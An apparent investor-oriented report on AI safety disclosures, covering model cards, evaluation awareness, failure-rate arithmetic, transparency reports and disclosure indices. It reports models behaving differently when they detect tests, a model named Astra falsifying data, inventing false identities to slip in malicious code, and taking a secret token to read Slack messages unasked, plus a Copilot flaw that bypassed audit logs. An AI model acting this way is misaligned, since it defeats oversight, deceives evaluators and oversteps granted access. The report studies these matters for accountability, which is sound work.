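Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a result out. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic explains why it did not publish full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had remarked so often that it was in a test that Anthropic did not trust the results. The decision was sensible and Anthropic was open about it, but it left readers with no figures for some of the most alarming behaviour the company tests for.

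### Models that recognise tests

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

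*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. It measured the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

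A model that can recognise tests may behave better in them, but the ability alone does not prove that it does. The most direct evidence is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

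Other evidence is more reassuring. Anthropic reports in its Claude Sonnet 5 card that test awareness has risen sharply but has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studies openly available models and finds only a weak link between recognising a test and acting differently, although it examines behaviour in depth in just one model. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded the simulated tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test.

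In some settings, models seldom mention tests in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the actual rate of recognition may be higher.

Researchers also disagree about what they are detecting. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes, which are tools that look for a concept in a model's internal activity, and finds that they respond mostly to the typical layout of a benchmark. If that is right, "awareness" is too strong a word. But the finding offers investors little reassurance, because a model that reacts to a benchmark's layout might still behave differently when an ordinary customer writes to it.

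In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to reason. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

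Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that UK AISI's cybersecurity exercise might be a simulation, and it may have attacked outsiders only because it judged them to be fake. This is only partly reassuring, because models can misjudge what is real. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

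### From zero failures to an expected loss

Suppose now that all five conditions hold. The figures in this example are invented. A developer draws 3,000 requests at random from those that users really make, tests each one independently, and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

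(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

This is the 95% upper bound. If users make 10 million requests of this kind a day, the bound allows for:

10,000,000 × 0.1% = 10,000 failures a day

The test result is therefore consistent with anything from zero to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the upper limit to ten a day, the developer would need to run three million tests without a failure. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, noting that a catastrophic failure that occurs in one of every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. At 10 million requests a day, that failure would happen about once a day.

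The 0.1% bound also requires the tests to be independent. Anthropic's scenarios for Haiku 4.5 were many similar variants of three basic stories. A thousand variants of each would make 3,000 tests, but they would not justify the bound, because a model that passes one variant will probably pass the next.

OpenAI's simulation of Astra produced no flags at the highest severity level in 54,218 tasks. By the same arithmetic, if the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000.

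An investor wants to know the expected loss, which requires two more numbers:

expected loss = number of requests × failure rate × cost per failure

Cards do not include the number of requests or the cost per failure, so the same test result can correspond to very different losses. In the invented example, if each failure cost the company $1, it would lose at most $10,000 a day, which a large company would hardly notice. At $1,000 each, the upper limit would be $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year.

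### Three proposed reporting standards

One proposal for making test results easier to judge is STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria would require a developer to identify the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to draw out the model's ability. The developer would also give an example question, a measure of uncertainty and a human score for comparison. It would state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, an independent body could see it and vouch for it instead.

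Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part. None met the other seven, which included an example question, full details of elicitation and what would change the developer's mind. A report could meet every criterion and still describe a poor test, because STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. It also does not cover red teaming or studies of how much a model helps human participants.

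*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that gathers published results for 5,816 models and marks what is missing. For each result, the tool shows whether an outsider could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether other reports agree. It has a technical view for researchers and a plain-language summary for readers such as regulators. The summary would suit most shareholders too.

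In the first findings from Evaluation Cards, about 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The tool shows these gaps, but it requires nothing of developers and doesn't give a pass or fail mark. Even a fully documented result can come from a poor test.

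Fairness Cards deal with bias, and the results of bias tests can depend heavily on the task chosen, as Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) show in *Position*. They gave one small open model four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted the answers that contained stereotyped words. For the group that fared worst, these words appeared in 4% of personnel memos and 23% of story continuations. An auditor with a 5% limit would pass the model on the memos but fail it on the stories.

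A Fairness Card would have eight compulsory sections. The developer would have to disclose its prompts, the groups and combinations of groups it compared, its scoring method and its plan for monitoring the product after release. It would also have to explain how it counted refusals, since a filter that refuses some groups more often than others is itself unfair. Critics object that companies would treat the card as a formality. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that it standardises disclosure but leaves the definition of fairness open, so people can at least see what they disagree about. They concede that a developer could still choose prompts that produce favourable results, and that the card would not directly measure unfair decisions about jobs or credit.

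All three standards would help a specialist decide how much to trust a score, but none covers the number of requests or the cost of a failure. An investor therefore still could not calculate an expected loss.

### Failures are more informative than passes

Developers could fairly reply that they write cards for users and researchers, not for investors estimating expected losses. A relative score on a hard test helps a customer choose between two models.

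A weak test can also reveal a serious hazard, because a single failure proves that a model can fail, at least under the conditions of the test, even though no number of passes proves that it is safe. UK AISI's exercise was artificial, and Astra may have recognised it as such, but it still showed that the model could invent false identities and make honest contributions to a software project to win the developers' trust, so that it could slip in malicious code.

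In a more ordinary example from OpenAI's simulation of staff coding, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Without asking for permission, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nobody can estimate the financial cost of such an incident from the card, but any company that gives Astra access to its systems can check whether the same thing could happen there.

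## What company-wide transparency reports contain

A transparency report covers a whole company's policies, testing and enforcement, so it could include how many people use the products, how often something goes wrong and what happens then, all of which model cards leave out. A few companies have published such figures, but most numbers in current reports count work that staff did.

### Four kinds of report

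Internet companies published transparency reports long before generative AI, mostly about government requests for user data or content removal. AI developers have adopted the format. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data, up from 71 a year earlier. It disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires periodic reports on content moderation, which cover government orders, user complaints and the use of automated tools, according to OpenAI's own report. The act requires risk assessments from the largest services as well. Transparency reports help investors who worry about privacy or censorship, but they contain little about whether a chatbot's answers hurt anyone.

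Google and Microsoft publish yearly reports on responsible AI that describe how each company governs the technology, with case studies. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) came out in February, and Alphabet has since cited it in opposing shareholder proposals. It features Gemini 3, an older generation of models than the one in Google Search as of December 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) is much longer and contains more figures.

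Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a short set of statistics online for each half-year. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers banned accounts, appeals and reports of child abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* covers child safety and government requests. The number of government requests had risen to 794 in the first half of 2026.

Misuse reports describe cases the company caught. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Some of the offenders had posed as law firms or US officials. Such cases are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't show how common misuse is because the company chooses which ones to publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that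 offenders usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. A single developer may therefore see only part of an operation.

### Activity and outcomes

An activity count measures what the company did, such as training sessions, reviews or red-team exercises. An outcome count measures what came of it: harm reports received, failures found, time taken to repair them, products delayed or withdrawn. The main counts in four current reports look like this:

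| Company | Period | Activity | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | Over 350 exercises by one red team | None for harms |
| Microsoft | 2025 for red-teaming and security cases, July 2025 to June 2026 for reviews | Nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI releases; over 450 reviews of sensitive uses; over 100 red-team operations | Over 600 AI safety or security cases, by type |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 11.4 million accounts banned; 398,000 appeals received | 42,000 bans overturned; 15,079 child-safety reports |
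| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 794 government data requests received | 126,597 child-safety reports |

Google's figure comes from its Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for ways to make products produce harmful text, images, audio or video. In 2025, the team "completed over 350 exercises". That is about seven a week, so Google evidently takes the work seriously enough to fund it. But the report doesn't define an exercise, which might be an afternoon spent testing one feature or a month testing a whole product, so readers can't tell whether Google's 350 exercises amount to more testing than Microsoft's 100 operations.

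To make the figure informative, Google would also have to report the size of a typical exercise and the share of launches the team tested. It would also have to report how many serious failures the team found, how many of those Google fixed before launch, how long the fixes took, and how many launches it delayed or cancelled as a result.

Even the number of failures is ambiguous alone. A team that finds few may be testing a safe product, or it may be bad at finding failures. A second team can help to tell these apart, by a method that biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Google's team finds 80 serious flaws in a product and outside testers, working separately on the same version, find 20, of which 16 are also on Google's list. Google's team has then caught 16 of the outsiders' 20, or 80%, which suggests a total of:

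80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 serious flaws

Together, the two teams have found 84 flaws, which leaves an estimated 16 or so undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other. Google already has outside organisations, including Apollo Research, assess its models, so it may be able to make such a comparison.

Microsoft's reviews raise the same difficulty. Its Sensitive Uses team examines AI that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Microsoft breaks down the 450 cases by subject (over 30% involved agents or similar autonomy) but not by result. Shareholders therefore can't tell whether the team rejected or changed many projects, which would show that it has some power, or approved all 450 unchanged, which they would want explained.

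Sometimes a disclosure omits only one number. Before releasing its image generator MAI-Image-2, Microsoft had people review more than 2,000 generated images, and they judged "only a very small number" to be potentially harmful. Microsoft must know roughly how many, but readers can't tell whether it was closer to two images, a rate of about 0.1%, or 20, a rate of about 1%.

### Security cases at Microsoft

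Microsoft publishes an outcome count. In 2025, its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions about possible problems, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. About 40% of these cases turned out not to be vulnerabilities or safety harms, or Microsoft could not reproduce them, which leaves roughly 360. Information disclosure accounted for 21.3% of all 600-plus cases (about 130), and "AI-derived harm" for 13% (about 80).

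An investor can use these figures to see where products fail, and can compare them with next year's to see whether the mix has changed. Like the counts in the AI Incident Database, the figures do not give a failure rate. Microsoft also does not report how severe the cases were or how long they took to close.

The report describes one case in more detail. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. Such an incident matters for a company that sells software to banks and governments. Shareholders would also want to know how long the flaw had existed.

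### Bans, appeals and child-safety reports

The number of accounts Anthropic bans has risen steeply, though not steadily. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 in the following six months. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. The next figure, 11.4 million, is almost eight times as high.

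More abuse could explain the jump in bans, but so could more users, better detection or one operator opening accounts in bulk. In 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also mentioned its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so the count may include people banned only for logging in from an unsupported country. That change came before the jump, so it can't explain it. Without the reasons for the bans and the total number of accounts, an investor can't tell whether 11.4 million is good or bad news.

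The appeals are more useful, because a successful appeal usually means that the company made a mistake. Anthropic overturned 4% of appeals in late 2024 and almost 11% in early 2026:

42,000 ÷ 398,000 ≈ 10.6%

At least 42,000 customers or would-be customers therefore lost access for a time, apparently wrongly. If Anthropic had been wrong equally often about people who did not appeal, the number would be about 1.2 million. It is probably far lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The total depends heavily on the error rate, which Anthropic could measure by rechecking a random sample of bans.

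US companies send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 are more than eight times Anthropic's 15,079. This doesn't mean ChatGPT is eight times as dangerous, because it has a very large number of users and a company that searches harder files more reports. OpenAI also warns that several reports can concern the same user or content. Anthropic separates its reports by detection method, with 12,614 from matching files against known abuse images and 2,018 from software that recognises new ones. Google's figures are harder to use because companies such as Google often don't separate AI-related reports from the rest, according to TechStory's *OpenAI Reports Record Surge in Child Exploitation Flags for 2025*.

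### How many users are in distress

The most informative figures that any developer has published on everyday risk are probably those in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of three kinds of trouble while using ChatGPT:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
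| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The row on suicide counts only explicit signs among users, but also implicit ones among messages. Some people appear in more than one row. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* turned the percentages into people, using OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users:

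800,000,000 × 0.15% = 1.2 million people a week

This measures exposure. Most of these people were presumably in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them. To estimate expected harm, an investor also needs to know how often ChatGPT responds badly, but OpenAI gave only a relative figure. It estimated that a recent update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If those were the shares of people who got a bad answer, 42,000 people a week would still get one in the first case and 4,200 in the second. The new model also met OpenAI's standards in 91% of test conversations, but these were deliberately hard cases, as in the system cards, so the other 9% does not show how often ChatGPT responds badly in ordinary use.

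The 1.2 million is itself uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that only 0.10% of users really show suicidal intent, and that the software catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else:

0.10% × 80% + 99.90% × 0.07% ≈ 0.15%

Almost half of the flagged users would then be false alarms, and the true number would be 800,000. Clinicians who rated the model's answers for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

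Even this rough figure is large enough to justify an investor asking the board for the actual failure rate, and for an updated estimate after each major release. By October 2026 OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, an older model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. That is very few compared with a million people a week, so the number of claims could grow a great deal if courts begin to find for the plaintiffs. OpenAI's newer figures are less useful for this purpose because they are test scores. It reports that recent models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86%. OpenAI also warned from the start that later estimates of distress might not be comparable with the first ones.

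In October 2026 OpenAI also published its first report on teenagers. They spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The second number matters more because the heaviest users are likely to be the ones at risk. OpenAI also said that users took a break or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. It didn't report how many teenagers stop within five minutes without a reminder, so this figure doesn't show that reminders work.

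On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when the group's test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the testers may not have waited for the parental controls to start working. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to work. Regular figures on how many alerts were sent and how long each took would help settle the dispute.

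### The companies' reasons for reporting process

Anthropic argues that developers have a responsibility to explain their processes, particularly while regulation is still changing. Microsoft has a more practical reason for explaining its own. An agent may combine several models with tools and a memory, and its behaviour changes with use, so a single test quickly goes out of date. A description of how the company monitors and repairs its systems stays useful for longer, and Microsoft's business customers need one to justify their own use of AI. Google sees responsibility as both reducing risks and improving people's lives, so its report includes figures for benefits, such as nearly a million screenings for an eye disease that can cause blindness. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, describes the report as procedural and largely aimed at reassuring users and policymakers.

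For the rarest dangers, companies have good reason to report their process rather than outcomes. A company that has never had a catastrophe has no outcomes to count, so shareholders can judge only whether its precautions seem sensible. An investor estimating risk has to leave out the benefits Google cites, such as eye screenings, because they do not offset the harm from a chatbot's bad advice to someone else. Google can still fairly cite those benefits to explain its purpose.

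The argument is weak for common harms because the companies already collect much of the evidence. Google says it gathers user feedback, usage logs and outside reports after a launch. Microsoft is developing internal tools for its leaders to track test results and incidents.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how staff review users who may be planning violence and when they contact the police, but the number of referrals came out through the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, and some of its investigators wanted to refer far more, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. One user whom OpenAI did not report allegedly killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026, and victims' families have filed seven lawsuits. An investor who had known the number of referrals earlier could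 at least have asked how many users staff had flagged and why so few cases reached the police.

As long as publication is voluntary, a company that counts its failures and publishes the result will look worse than one that doesn't. This also gives companies a motive to withhold figures, though they seldom mention it. OpenAI surrounded its estimate of suicidal intent among its users with caveats, and it still led to headlines about a million people a week. Rivals that published no estimate avoided such headlines, although some of their users must be in distress too.

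## Which risk assessments are missing

Several groups of researchers have graded AI developers by comparing what they publish with a list of what they could publish. The lists and grades differ, but many of the same gaps appear in more than one study. Developers publish a good deal about what their models can do and which uses they forbid, but much less about how people use the models after release, how many of those people are harmed, and what the harm costs.

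### What 13 companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific piece of information, such as the energy used to train a model or the number of monthly users of each main product, and a company gets one point for disclosing it in enough detail. This was the third edition of the index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities started in 2023.

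Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The team then showed each company its draft scores, and the companies' replies raised the average by almost ten points. A shareholder working alone from public documents would probably have found less than the final scores suggest.

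The final scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image generator Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, with an average of 41. The best-known developers were in the middle: Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The scores apply to each company's main model as of May 2025, so they say nothing about the documents for Argon or Astra. The averages by subject show where companies were most and least open:

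| Subject | Average share of points | What the indicators ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Size, languages, subjects covered |
| Usage | 25% | How much people use the model, where and for what |
| Computing power | 26% | Amount used, energy, carbon, water |
| Impact | 29% | Main products, number of users, large business and government customers |
| Sources of training data | 31% | Websites, licences, paid workers, user conversations |
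| Risks | 32% | Which risks the company considered and tested, and who else tested them |
| Acceptable use | 69% | Forbidden uses and how the company enforces the rules |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. A model can score well on questions it has already seen, but no company adequately disclosed how much of its test material also appeared in its training data.

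IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. But IBM sells its models to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products and therefore have reason to ask questions. It also put the cost of building its model at only about $10 million, so rivals presumably have less to learn from it than from the largest models. (The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say did not affect the scores.)

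The totals are a limited guide for investors, because an organization chart earns as many points as a full set of risk tests. None of the 100 indicators covers how many people a model has harmed or what a failure would cost the company.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average was 58 in 2024, so on the face of it companies became much more secretive within a year. Most of the fall, however, came from changes in which companies the researchers scored:

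58 → about 55, because five companies dropped out

55 → 49, because the nine that remained scored lower

49 → 41, because four low scorers joined (DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, xAI and Midjourney with 14 each)

Even the six-point fall among the nine is hard to interpret, because the researchers had rewritten the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones, some with stricter requirements. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. Stanford HAI, the centre's parent institute, also mentions the changed criteria when it reports the fall.

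The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting reports, which may have lowered their scores, since reports prepared by companies scored about twice as high as those the researchers prepared.

The average also does not show the large gains and losses by individual companies. IBM gained 31 points and the business software company Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

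Items that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline than the averages. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the energy use and carbon emissions of training, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Meta listed the kinds of answer that Llama 2 should not give, but Wan and colleagues found no such list for Llama 4. OpenAI described in its GPT-4 card how automated filters and human reviewers catch people who break its rules, and when it warns, suspends or bans them. Its o3 card, two years later, contained far less on the subject.

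Some disclosure gaps continued into 2026. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reports that Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, which usually means data that contains leaked test questions. The analysis found comparable steps backwards in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also criticised a safeguard that made Anthropic's model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Customers who don't know about such a safeguard can't allow for it and may conclude that the product is unreliable.

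### Workers, discrimination and the environment

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for a full account.

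Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison somewhat favors the outsiders, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for these subjects and kept mainly peer-reviewed ones, which were bound to go into some detail. But 0.77 is low even without the comparison, because it means that a typical developer's treatment of a typical subject fell short of a vague mention.

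Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how many people it or its contractors pay to read disturbing material, in which countries and on what terms. Just 8% of the developers' reports covered this subject, and outside studies of it were almost as rare.

Companies do test for bias, but only in the model itself. Such tests cannot show whether a bank using the model refuses more loans to one group than another, because that depends on the bank's instructions, its customers and what its staff do with the answers. Reuel and colleagues left these effects out of their study because developers often do not know enough about how customers use the model. That is reasonable when a developer sells to banks, but less so when it runs the product itself, as Google does with Search.

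Environmental reporting has fallen the most. Its average score on the three-point scale fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025, though these averages cover only four and 11 models respectively. Wan and colleagues found that ten of their 13 companies disclosed none of the main environmental figures for training. Meta, however, reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent before counting its purchases of clean energy.

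Some companies now publish the footprint of an average request instead of their total footprint. To calculate the total, a shareholder needs the number of requests, which companies seldom publish. If a request used 0.3 watt-hours (an invented figure), a billion requests a day would use 300 megawatt-hours and ten billion would use 3,000. The difference affects the company's electricity bill as well as the climate.

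### Children, false answers and deception

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examines how developers organise their documents and what they omit. It counts 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A shareholder who searches ten cards for the same heading may therefore miss information listed under another.

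They then scored 50 models against a checklist that gives most weight to safety. Documents lost the most points on three subjects: deceptive behaviour, hallucination and child safety. Each was worth up to four points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each:

| Subject | Points lost | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | 148 | 74% |
| Hallucination | 124 | 62% |
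| Child safety | 116 | 58% |

The ranking depends partly on the weights. Privacy was worth only two points per model, so it could not have lost more than 100 points in total, or ranked near the top. Still, the low marks for child safety should worry investors, since children use general-purpose chatbots and several of the lawsuits against developers concern young people. OpenAI's under-18 tests and its report on teenagers are fairly recent exceptions.

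The low marks for hallucination concern whether developers report tests at all, not how much false information their products spread.

The scoring was automated. Software searched the web for documents on each subject, and three language models judged by majority vote whether those documents covered it in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so the method is cheap enough to repeat after every release, but the three language models may make the same mistakes. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help find documents. It found information that people had missed on about 13 indicators per company, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so an expert had to check its work.

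xAI scored about 80% in the study by Mamirov and colleagues but only 14 out of 100 in the one by Wan and colleagues. Both scores may be accurate. Mamirov and colleagues examined later models and gave 45% of the marks to safety and critical risks, which are the focus of xAI's card for Grok 4.1. Wan and colleagues asked many more questions about data, computing power and use. A board that quotes one of these scores in its own favour should also say which subjects the score covers.

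### Independent review and internal use

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators, and a panel of seven outside experts turned this into grades. Here are two of the grades beside the results of the 2025 studies, for companies that appear in all three:

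| Company | Transparency index (out of 100) | Detail on social impacts (out of 3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 0.51 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 1.30 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0.74 | C+ | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.77 | F | D− |
| Meta | 31 | 1.18 | D+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.32 | F | D− |

A long model card can still omit whole subjects. Anthropic has the best grade for sharing information but the second-lowest score for detail on social impacts. Its model cards run to hundreds of pages, mostly about dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

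The information-sharing grade calls for some caution. One of its ten indicators records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or not answering its questions, neither of which has much to do with whether shareholders are well informed. The experts could also weight the indicators as they liked. The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that their reports are true.

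The experts' comments on risk assessment are more useful to an investor than the grades. The experts identified three omissions that nearly all the companies share.

Human uplift trials are one missing assessment. In these trials, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference in their results shows how much the model adds. None of the nine companies had run one on the main model the institute assessed. Anthropic's later exercise with 16 participants and Mythos 5.2 came closer, but graders had to estimate how long the work would have taken without the model.

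Almost no company has outsiders check its own safety tests. Several let outsiders run separate tests, but the developer often pays for them, and it is not always clear whether the testers may publish what they find. Payment alone doesn't make a tester's work worthless, since companies also pay their financial auditors. It matters more whether the tester can publish an unwelcome result.

The last missing assessment covers the risk from models that employees use before public release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to this internal use, and it said that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad use inside the company. This matters to shareholders because employees' agents may have access to the company's source code and private data. A failure could therefore damage the company before the model has any outside users, and a model card published on release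 day would come too late to warn anyone.

One panel member also thought that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to test. The institute lists harms that its own tests of current models miss, including self-harm, damage to education and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. Some of these would be very hard to measure.

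### The number of people and the cost

Two omissions do the most to prevent investors from estimating risk, and the first is the number of people affected. According to Wan and colleagues, no company published detailed statistics in 2025 on how much people used its main model. Anthropic went further than most with an analysis of a million conversations, but it covers what people use Claude for and not how often Claude fails them. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent is still unusual.

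The second missing assessment is an estimate of what a failure would cost financially. Neither Wan and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute looked for one, probably because they were not writing for investors. Reuel and colleagues included financial cost among their seven subjects, but they meant the cost of building and running a model. Losses from a failure can be large. One of the institute's experts mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Developers could argue that estimates of such losses belong in securities filings rather than model cards, which is reasonable if the filings contain them.

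### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics complained that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Google later published a six-page card. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the rapid development of AI, says the card came almost a month after the release. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that it had not gone back on its commitments and that a fuller report would come with the final version. On 28 April, it updated the card to mention outside testers but did not name them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

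Part of this argument is about what counts as a release. Google treated the March version as preliminary, but people were already using it, and a false answer from a preliminary version can do as much harm as one from a final version.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. This reason makes sense for biological weapons, where a weaker model adds little to the risk from a stronger one already on the market. It makes less sense for everyday hazards such as false answers, because a cheap model of modest ability may well give more of them than the best model, and more people may use it.

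In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, its most advanced model at the time, without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company has published cards for later models, including Grok 4.20.

In February 2026 OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the company had broken a Californian AI safety law by omitting safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. But it conceded to Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Shareholders have little chance of checking whether the company followed the framework if specialists and the company cannot agree on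 what it requires.

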